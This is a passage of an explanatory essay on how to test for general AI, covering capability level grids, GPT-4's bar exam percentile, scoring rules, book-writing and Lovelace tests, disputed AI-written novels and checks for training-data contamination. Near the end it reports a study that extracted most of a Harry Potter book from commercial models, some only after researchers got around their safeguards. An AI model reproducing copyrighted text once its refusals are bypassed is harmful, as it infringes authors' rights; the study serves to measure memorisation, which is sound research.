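| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
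| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

(Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a later revision.)

The two columns keep Deep Blue's chess from counting as progress towards generality. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the required percentile on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. For example, Morris and colleagues rated the language models of September 2023 Emerging overall because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

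The grid also shows how much existing definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many earlier uses of the term. They place OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels higher, at Exceptional. A system could therefore meet many earlier definitions and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

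They deliberately don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people don't perform consistently on every task either.

The phrase "skilled adults" causes a less obvious problem, because the comparison group changes with the task. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, they would presumably compare its X-ray readings with radiologists' and its Finnish translations with those of people who know Finnish. A Competent AGI would have to match the median member of each group. That standard may be unremarkable for any one task, but no single human could meet it on most tasks.

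Evaluators can also easily switch comparison groups by mistake. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Under their own rule, they should compare it with people skilled at drawing, and beating most of the general public doesn't put a system in the top tenth of illustrators.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many American states must pass to practise law. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the essays. The most common pass mark is 270.

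The bar exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated GPT-4's. Martínez (2024) found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the figure roughly matches a chart from a similar exam held in Illinois in February 2019. Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are a weak comparison group. In 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the February exam in Illinois were repeating it. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4 had answered questions from a July exam, so a February chart is an odd choice.

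Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups without changing its score:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows rest on assumptions, because Martínez had no full set of first-timers' scores. He assumed a bell curve around their average of 287.6 and inferred its width from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below 298 and 31% score below 270. To compare GPT-4 only with those who passed, one removes the 31% who failed from both the people it beat and the total:

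$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} = \frac{0.31}{0.69} \approx 0.45$$

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez thinks the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with lawyers. These comparisons seem right, but candidates only need to pass, so few have reason to aim for more than a safe margin above 270, and their scores may understate what they could do.

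The prompt affected GPT-4's percentile as much as the choice of comparison group did. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5% when he told it that it was taking the bar exam and gave it sample questions with worked answers. Among people who passed the exam, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for the multiple-choice half.

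The essay marks are even less certain. The graders were lawyers with no training in marking the bar exam. They didn't report using an official marking scheme, and they initially knew which answers were GPT-4's. If their marks were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 15th percentile of successful candidates to below the 5th.

Martínez accepts that GPT-4 very probably passed, since its essay marks would have to be very inaccurate to erase a margin of 28 points. A pass mark in points doesn't depend on who else took the exam, so it is a steadier threshold than a percentile. But a pass mark for lawyers was chosen to license people, and it is a poor measure of how a machine compares with them.

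### Averages and minimums

The bar exam adds the scores from its two halves, so GPT-4's multiple-choice answers made up for its weaker essays. GPT-4 would also have passed a stricter exam that required 135 on each half, but its essay score was only five points above that minimum. With an essay score nine points lower, it would have failed the stricter exam.

The rule for combining scores makes a much bigger difference when a system is more uneven. In this invented example, the pass mark is 80:

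| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a contract | 98 | 82 |
| Translating a letter | 97 | 81 |
| Fixing a program | 95 | 83 |
| Checking accounts | 96 | 80 |
| Reading a floor plan | 34 | 84 |
| **Average** | **84** | **82** |
| **Lowest score** | **34** | **80** |

If the average has to reach 80, both systems pass and A looks slightly better. If every task has to reach 80, only B passes. If at least four of the five tasks have to reach 80, A passes again. Marcus and Brundage's bet similarly allows two failures in ten.

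An average score suits a buyer who can use A for the work it does well and give the floor plans to somebody else. It is a poor rule for judging whether a system is general, because a general system would have no task that it does as badly as A does the floor plans.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts the average and the minimum at two ends of one scale. For *n* scores, the general formula is

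$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. It becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the lowest score as p approaches minus infinity. Because the lowest score alone hides most progress, Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

This measure gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7% when applied to the domain scores from *A Definition of AGI*, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. (Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the original paper's.) Much of the gap between GPT-5's two figures comes from its lack of long-term memory storage. If its score in that domain rose from 0% to 30%, its average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 55%.

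Fourati argues that his measure is more faithful because 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because those results depend on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles. Harder or easier puzzles would have produced scores closer to a different formula's result. The better argument for his measure is that it penalises large gaps without reducing every uneven system to zero.

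*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) goes further than Fourati by applying a minimum twice. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, takes a system's worst result within each family, and requires that result to reach a threshold in every family. Adding a test can never raise a system's score under this rule, so more thorough testing sets a higher bar. More tests also make a chance failure more likely. A system that passes each of 100 independent tests 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing them all.

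Testers can guard against an unreasonable minimum by first checking how many people in the baseline pass it.

### One success or reliable success

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Burnell and colleagues warn that results can vary greatly between runs, particularly on complex tasks with many steps. A tester therefore has to decide how many attempts to allow and how many must succeed.

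If a system succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *q*^*k*. For five attempts, the results are:

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

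A system that usually fails can look competent if its developers publish the best of five attempts. Requiring success every time can make a good system look unreliable. One reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement complained that their bet doesn't require repeatable success, so a single legal brief without invented facts might count even if it was a fluke.

Extra attempts are fair when the system can recognise its own successes. A programmer who runs a program, sees it crash and fixes it is doing the job properly, and so is a machine that does this. But if the system writes five legal briefs and a person picks the only sound one, that person has supplied part of the legal skill. The people the system is compared with should get the same number of attempts.

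A required success rate of 80% instead of 50% can shrink the apparent size of the tasks that a system can handle. Suppose it has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work and completes ten-hour tasks half of the time. Its chance of completing a task that takes *t* hours is then

$$0.5^{\,t/10}$$

The system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than nine minutes. On a test made of five-hour tasks it would succeed about 71% of the time, so it would pass at a threshold of 50% and fail at 80%. Neither threshold necessarily matches human performance. If skilled people also complete those tasks only 70% of the time, a tester who requires 80% is requiring the machine to outperform them.

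An overall success rate of 80% can also have two different causes. One system might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, while another might have an 80% chance of success on every task. After three attempts at each task, the first system will still have solved 80% of them, while the second will have solved about 99% at least once. A test of generality should therefore repeat each task often enough to show whether a system lacks breadth, like the first, or reliability, like the second.

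### How high the bar should be

The case for a low bar is that most people would fail a high one, and nobody concludes that most people lack general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, hold this view. Their commentary in *Nature* says that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

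Chen and colleagues compare three tiers of evidence, as Erika Johnson explains in a summary for the University of California. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues believe that leading language models have reached the expert tier, and that AGI doesn't require the superhuman tier because few humans reach it.

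This is a good argument against requiring Nobel-level discoveries. It is less convincing as proof that AGI has arrived, because most people would fail the expert tier too. People count as generally intelligent largely because of ordinary abilities, such as learning a new job over several weeks, and an olympiad medal is only indirect evidence that a machine has those abilities. A test that sets a low standard of performance still needs to require it across many kinds of task.

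At the other extreme, a machine is compared with society as a whole and has to match whoever is good at each task. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly rejects this standard. Its definition is meant to measure human-level AI, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people know between them. Definitions based on work come much closer to the society-wide standard. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is done by people with different skills, including surgeons, actuaries and plumbers.

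The argument for this high bar is that an AI system's consequences depend on how it compares with specialists. A company with a legal problem chooses between the system and a lawyer, not the median adult, and for its next problem it might need an engineer. The high bar therefore suits the question of when AI could replace most workers. It doesn't suit the question of whether a machine has roughly the breadth of a human mind, because no human mind would pass.

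Aguilera Briones cites a survey, older than the current models, that used an even more demanding standard. Experts estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. But the experts gave full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116, although machines that outdid workers at every task would seem able to take over nearly all jobs. The 69-year gap between such similar standards suggests that forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the question describes the standard.

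## Can writing an original book serve as a test?

Most adults have never written a book, so a test that requires one can't use the median adult as its comparison group. Supporters of the test value it because writing a good book requires many abilities over a long stretch of work, and because there is no answer key that a developer could use to train a system.

In their bet about AI at the end of 2027, Marcus and Brundage word the task as "With little or no human involvement, write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction." Their judges have broad discretion. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guide to what is reasonable. They also allow some tailoring of the system, since nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without having seen a film.

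Another version, informally called "Book AGI", requires a system to take a prompt of no more than one paragraph and write a book of at least 200 pages that reaches the New York Times bestseller list.

Book AGI has the firmer threshold, because anybody can check the list. But sales depend on publicity and fashion as well as on the text, and a novel advertised as machine-written might sell because people were curious. The rule restricts the prompt but not editing or the number of books the system may write before one sells. Marcus and Brundage's wording excludes most human help but leaves "Pulitzer-caliber" undefined. Ten person-weeks is also a lot of effort for a task with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage presumably mean time spent setting up the system, but a person could devise a whole plot in much less time.

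### What a book demands that an exam doesn't

An exam answer may fill a page, but a novel of 100,000 words has to stay consistent throughout. For example, a character who loses a finger in chapter 2 can't have ten in chapter 30. *Lost in Stories* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which coherence declined as texts grew longer, and models struggled at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process).

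Better software around the model can reduce this problem. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a harness that keeps a record of the characters, past events and what still has to happen in the plot. In their tests with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the target length grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words. Wan and Chen still describe full-length novels as challenging, and consistency doesn't guarantee that a book is interesting.

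Unlike an exam candidate, who is given the question, a novelist also has to choose a subject that will hold a stranger's attention for ten hours. If a user asks a model for a novel about two sisters who inherit a failing lighthouse museum, the user has already made part of that choice.

A novelist also makes thousands of decisions that nobody can mark as right or wrong, such as whether to cut a chapter or let a character lie. In mathematics, a program can check a model's answers, so developers can train the model on millions of scored attempts. To score a novel, they would need readers' opinions, and readers often disagree.

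### The Lovelace Test

The idea that machines lack originality is much older than language models. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought the real question was whether a machine could surprise people.

In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a test of origination to replace Turing's, which they thought encouraged programmers to build tricks. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates its conditions. A machine passes if:

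1. It produces an output.
2. The output results from a process the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fault.
3. The machine's designer, or anyone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

A language model easily meets the first two conditions. Its output is partly random, but its developers can reproduce it by recording the random numbers and running the model again. Whether the model meets the third condition depends on what counts as an explanation.

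Developers can reproduce any sentence from a model by repeating its arithmetic. If that counts as explaining the sentence, no program can pass the test. Riedl reports a similar objection, that anyone able to build a machine could eventually explain its output. For a learning system, they could work out which data led to the output.

If an explanation has to give reasons, such as why the detective lies to her sister in chapter 4, developers usually can't provide one, so nearly everything a model writes would pass, including bad poems. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues similarly that generative models come closer to passing because no human expert is behind their output, but adds that a system must also be able to claim the work as its own.

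The test is therefore either impossible or far too easy for current models. Researchers who learned to trace a model's choices could also turn a pass into a failure without changing the model, so a company could protect its pass by not doing that research.

### Riedl's version

Riedl proposed a test that relies on an evaluator's demands instead of the designer's explanation. The evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. In his example, the story must have aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves save the world with help from a talking cat. The system passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets every constraint. A referee who knows the art form can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator doesn't judge beauty, and the work can be as clumsy as an unskilled person's.

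Riedl also describes a way to compare systems. Each evaluator starts with one constraint, adds another in every round and stops at the first failure. The score is the average number of rounds passed. If a system fails in round 5 with one evaluator, round 9 with another and round 13 with a third, it has passed 4, 8 and 12 rounds, so it scores 8. (Riedl's formula averages the numbers of the failed rounds instead, which would give 9.)

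In 2014, Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass the test. A current chatbot can write the story about the cat in seconds. For longer work, volunteers in *MultiGhostBench* (2026) read sample passages from AI-generated books and rated them 4.66 out of 5 on average for following the instructions and outline. Current models would probably get through many rounds, but nobody could say they had passed, because Riedl set no threshold. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) also lists the large amount of human work the test requires as a drawback.

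The best feature of Lovelace 2.0 is that the evaluator is free to choose the constraints. An evaluator who invents an odd combination after training has ended can be fairly confident that the system hasn't seen the resulting story. But this means that the evaluator chooses the subject instead of the machine. A pass shows that the system can carry out someone else's idea at an amateur level, far below the standard of a Pulitzer-winning book.

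### Is the writing good?

Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, has repeatedly compared AI writing with that of trained or professional writers. In 2024, he and his colleagues had ten creative writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories, according to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that stories by successful professionals passed three to ten times as many tests as the AI stories.

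A later experiment gave a very different result when the models had extra training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. For each task, a writer got 20 excerpts by a famous author, a description of the author's style and a summary of another passage by the same author. The writer then wrote that passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

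The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on chosen material. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage in question. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

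This is how often readers chose the AI passage:

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The right-hand column gives the researchers' own estimates, and the other column converts their odds ratios into percentages. The odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the results are. For trained writers judging the quality of the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 1.87, which sounds like a preference of nearly two to one. But it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds:

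$$\left(\frac{0.58}{0.42}\right)^2 \approx 1.9$$

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to use the same expert judgments. It reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI writing in 62% afterwards. These figures count the majority verdict of three judges on each pair, which exaggerates a small preference. If each judge independently chooses the AI passage 58% of the time, the majority will choose it for about 62% of pairs.

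The human writers were also imitating famous authors. The fine-tuned model beat these talented early-career writers at imitating Kazuo Ishiguro, among others, but it wasn't compared with the famous authors themselves. The researchers left their passages out of the contest for quality because readers might have recognised them. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better without fine-tuning.

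The choice of judges matters a great deal, because a system could do well with people who buy bestsellers but badly with a Pulitzer jury. Before fine-tuning, most general readers preferred the prompted models' writing, while trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

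### From a page to a whole book

A 450-word passage is less than half a per cent of a 100,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that such a passage may not reflect plot, character development or structure. In their experiment, the original authors had already supplied the events and characters.

Researchers have evaluated longer AI texts, but mostly by sampling them. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people read five passages from each of ten AI-generated books, all by different models, and rated the books. Coherence averaged more than 4 out of 5, but agreement between raters was only 0.17. *MultiGhostBench* also used five passages per book, and its two raters gave average scores of 4.45 for coherence and 3.73 for engagement.

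Five passages can't reveal much about a book's structure. Suppose a book has 200 passages, and one in chapter 19 contradicts one in chapter 2. A random sample of five would include both about once in 2,000 tries. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) used AI models to score stories of 20 and 100 pages, and the researchers checked samples of the scores against the relevant text. No published study appears to have had readers compare complete AI-written and human-written books without knowing which were which.

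### Is it original?

A well-written page is weak evidence of ability if the system copied it. *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAVEN, a set of measures of how much generated text differs from the model's training text. Its simplest measure counts n-grams, or sequences of n words. For example, "The grey cat slept" contains the two-word sequences "the grey", "grey cat" and "cat slept". A sequence is new if it appears neither in the training text nor earlier in the same text.

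McCoy and colleagues compared models with human writing from the same kind of source, because people repeat common phrases too. In text from models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for people. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text had a higher share of new sequences than the human text. But GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. A good average therefore doesn't show that a particular book is original, and a tester would have to check the book itself.

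A high score for novelty isn't enough either, since random words would get one. McCoy and colleagues found that every change to the models' settings that made the text more novel also made it worse. Their method also requires a model's training text, and GPT-2 was the largest model for which they could get it. Testers of a commercial model can compare its book only with texts they can search.

Even a perfect search for copied wording would miss copied ideas. Another common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. In this invented example, each sentence has seven words:

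| Sentence | Words shared in order with the original | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The dog slept by the warm stove (original) | | |
| The old dog dozed near the stove | the, dog, the, stove | 4/7, or 57% |
| A spaniel snoozed beside the hot range | the | 1/7, or 14% |

The third sentence describes the same scene as the original but shares only one word with it. Similarly, the AI passages in Chakrabarty's experiment shared little wording with the famous authors' passages (ROUGE-L scores of only 0.16 to 0.23), but took their events from summaries of those passages.

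Measuring the originality of plots is harder. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues measured how often plot elements reappear when models write more stories. The models kept reusing the same elements but rarely recreated plots that people had written. This is good evidence that AI stories resemble one another, but weaker evidence that they copy earlier books, because a model could invent a plot and then repeat it.

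People also reuse plots. Shakespeare took the story of *Romeo and Juliet* from an English poem, and few readers think less of the play for it. Many great human books would fail a test that required an entirely new plot, so the test's designers would need to know how much borrowing is normal in books of the quality they want.

### Who wrote it?

Even a brilliant and original book is weak evidence of a model's general intelligence if a person did the difficult parts. Suppose a model writes a good chapter 80% of the time, and a novel has 30 chapters. If the attempts are independent, the model has about a 0.1% chance of writing every chapter well. If a person reads four drafts of each chapter and keeps a good one if there is one, the chance of a good book rises to about 95%. The person hasn't written a word, and readers can't detect the selection from the finished text.

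A prompt can hide just as much human work, since one paragraph is long enough to contain a clever premise, a twist and an ending. The record of characters and events in Wan and Chen's harness would help with any novel, but a harness with ready-made plots would supply part of the story.

Books written openly with AI rarely show how much of the work the AI did. The South African novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Focus.ua's *ШІ пише романи, авторів цькують, а видавці бояться скандалів* (2026) adds that she doesn't rely entirely on AI for craft or composition. Her output shows how much AI can speed up a skilled author, but not what it would write without one. She also advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI.

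Publishers have also bought several complete novels that were later withdrawn or publicly disputed over suspected AI use. The publishers' editors' reactions might have served as an informal blind test of whole books, but nobody has established which parts, if any, AI wrote.

- **Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*.** This self-published horror novel reached editors at two imprints of the publisher Hachette without setting off any alarm that they acted on, as Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI*, recounts. A reader on Reddit had wondered in May 2025, six months before the British edition came out, whether AI wrote all of it. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew the British edition and cancelled the American one. Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, had put the figure at 78%. Rowe, in *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves*, reports that Ballard denies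 writing it with AI and says that an acquaintance she hired as an editor may have used it.
- **Jerry Falade's *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*.** Fourteen publishers bid for this crime novel, which sold for more than $2 million, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. His agents then withdrew it. In a letter that Substack's *An author’s $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use* quotes, one of them wrote that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". Falade says he used AI only for research, and has posted messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.
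- **H.M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth*.** This novel led the Publishers Weekly hardcover fiction list that the Associated Press (2026) carried in August. Substack gives its Pangram score as 60%. Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos* reports that Wolfe denies the allegations, and that Simon & Schuster stands by her and rejects conclusions from detectors that have produced false positives.

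*Daggermouth* comes closest to meeting the Book AGI criterion, but it wouldn't pass even if the detector were right. A score of 60% would still mean that a person wrote a large share of the book, and nobody has shown that the book came from a single short prompt.

Detectors can't solve this problem. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's, so it missed nearly all the AI writing that readers liked best. It didn't misclassify any of the human passages, but those were short texts from a few dozen writers. Detectors also examine only wording, so they can't show whether a person devised the plot or picked the best of 50 drafts.

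Authors suspected of using AI have tried to prove that they wrote their books themselves. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has offered drafts, handwritten notes and research as evidence, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that the Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien gave up compiling such evidence in October 2026, after his novel had dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt over allegations of AI use and plagiarism.

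Drafts can show that a person worked on a book, but they cannot show that people did almost nothing, which is what someone claiming AGI has to prove. In *A literary A.I. scandal arrives (This week in books)*, Bransford (2026) writes about a prize-winning story that readers suspected was AI-generated, and expects people eventually to stop caring whether a writer used AI. That may well happen, but the test would still require knowing how much people contributed to the book.

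A tester would probably have to supervise the writing from the beginning. An independent organisation could fix the prompt and the harness, run the system once, keep a full record and send the unedited book to the judges mixed in with human manuscripts. This would also provide the missing blind comparison of whole books. It would cost far more than running a detector, though Marcus and Brundage's budget of $1 million would be more than enough.

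### A test that most people would fail

Readers of Marcus and Brundage's bet pointed out that hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-caliber book, which is a good reason not to require one for AGI.

Writing an original book could be sufficient evidence of general intelligence without being necessary for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a generally intelligent system has a 5% chance of writing such a book on one attempt, and a narrower system has a 0.1% chance. A pass is then strong evidence of generality, because it is 50 times as likely from the general system. A failure is almost no evidence either way, because the general system fails 95% of the time and the narrower one 99.9%.

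This holds only if testers count the attempts. If each system gets 1,000 tries, the general one is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the narrower one has a 63% chance, so the general system is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass. Book AGI is particularly vulnerable because so many books are published. American publishers and authors released more than 4 million books in 2025, and The Week cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found AI-generated text in about half of that year's books on Amazon. With so many attempts, an occasional bestseller would prove little. Marcus and Brundage's use of the plural "books", in both fiction and non-fiction, helps because it requires more than one success.

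The argument also depends on a narrower system being unlikely to pass the test. Riedl supports this by arguing that a story requires common sense, planning and an understanding of other minds. But chess once seemed to require general intelligence too, and Deep Blue won without it. Fiction seems much harder than chess to reduce to a narrow skill, since a novel can be about anything. However, language models are trained on more novels than any person could read, so some of what looks like judgment in a new book may come from similar writing in the training text.

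## Can anyone show that a system never saw the answer?

A test that asks for an original book or theory requires the system to produce the work without having been trained on it. Anyone checking this must first decide which material the system must not have seen, and for most commercial models only the developer knows what was in the training data.

### What counts as having seen it

The weakest version of the requirement excludes only the work itself from the training text. A developer could delete Einstein's papers but leave in thousands of textbooks that explain them, or delete a novel but leave in its reviews, its French translation and the script of the film version. A model trained on the remaining text could come very close to the original with little invention of its own.

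Excluding the whole subject is better, but it is hard to say where a subject ends. To remove relativity, a developer would also have to find the science-fiction novels in which one twin ages more slowly than the other, and the manuals that explain why clocks on navigation satellites need correcting. Removing too much would be unfair to the system, since Einstein knew his subject well. Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein built on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the ideas of the physicist Ernst Mach, and turned to his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for the geometry of curved space.

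Excluding all books would disqualify human novelists too, since they learn what a novel is by reading novels. A fairer standard allows the system whatever the human author could have known, but excludes the work itself and anything derived from it. A tester can apply this to a past discovery by limiting the system to material from before the discovery was made. The standard excludes almost nothing when the task is to write a new novel, so the tester has to check the finished book for copied wording and plots.

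### Checking a model from the outside

The most direct check is to search the training text. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish theirs, but most keep it secret. Even when the text is public, a search finds only wording that resembles the query. Suppose a test asks how long a snail will take to get out of a well if it climbs three metres each day and slips back two each night. A system could learn the method from a Polish puzzle about a frog on a ladder, with different numbers, but a search for the snail puzzle won't find it.

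A tester without access to the training text can give the model the first half of an item and check whether it produces the rest word for word. Some benchmark writers make this easier by putting a long random string in their files. If a model can complete the string, the string must have been in its training text, because it is too random to guess. But the file may have been there even if the model can't complete the string, since models usually retain exact wording only for passages that appear many times in training.

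Researchers have used the same technique on whole books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, worked with models whose parameters anyone can download. This let them calculate the probability that a model would continue a passage exactly, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_{50}$$

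A model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 tries. At 99%, it would succeed 61% of the time. A high chance of reproducing a passage is therefore very unlikely unless the model has stored it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing 50-token passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that it had memorised almost the entire book. But they found that even the largest models they tested hadn't memorised most books.

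Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tried commercial models, where they could see only the output. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book came back nearly word for word, in long stretches:

| Model | Share of the book | Did they have to get around its safeguards first? |
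|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it later refused to continue |

These models are from 2025, and Harry Potter is an extreme case because so many copies and quotations exist. Still, the result means that nobody can defend a machine-written book by saying a model couldn't have a whole novel stored in it. GPT-4.1 may have memorised more than its 4% suggests, because it refused to go on and the experiment couldn't measure how much it had retained. A developer can train a model to refuse in this way without removing anything it has memorised.

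### Comparing old and new questions

Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff date, the date at which its training text ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests that exposure helped with the earlier questions, but the later ones may simply be harder. A second model with a later cutoff helps to tell these apart. In this invented example, one model's training text ends in June 2025 and the other's in June 2026:

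| | Questions from early 2025 | Questions from late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff June 2025 | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Cutoff June 2026 | 84% | 80% | −4 points |

The second model could have seen both sets, so its four-point drop roughly estimates how much harder the later questions are. That leaves about 16 points of the first model's drop to explain by exposure. The estimate is rough because the second model is newer and may also be better at hard questions. The comparison also needs large samples, since with only 50 questions in each set, a ten-point difference could easily be chance.

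This method relies on the developer's word for the cutoff date. Developers often keep training a model for months after collecting the main body of text, and the later material may be more recent. If the model can search the web during the test, it could find the answer there whatever the cutoff date.

The remaining check is to write new questions. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about yet, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. The Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a later test, for which physicists wrote 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a world-class expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. In several cases the physicists first marked Astra's answer wrong,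 then found the mistake in their own solution, so at least in those cases Astra can't have been repeating their answer.

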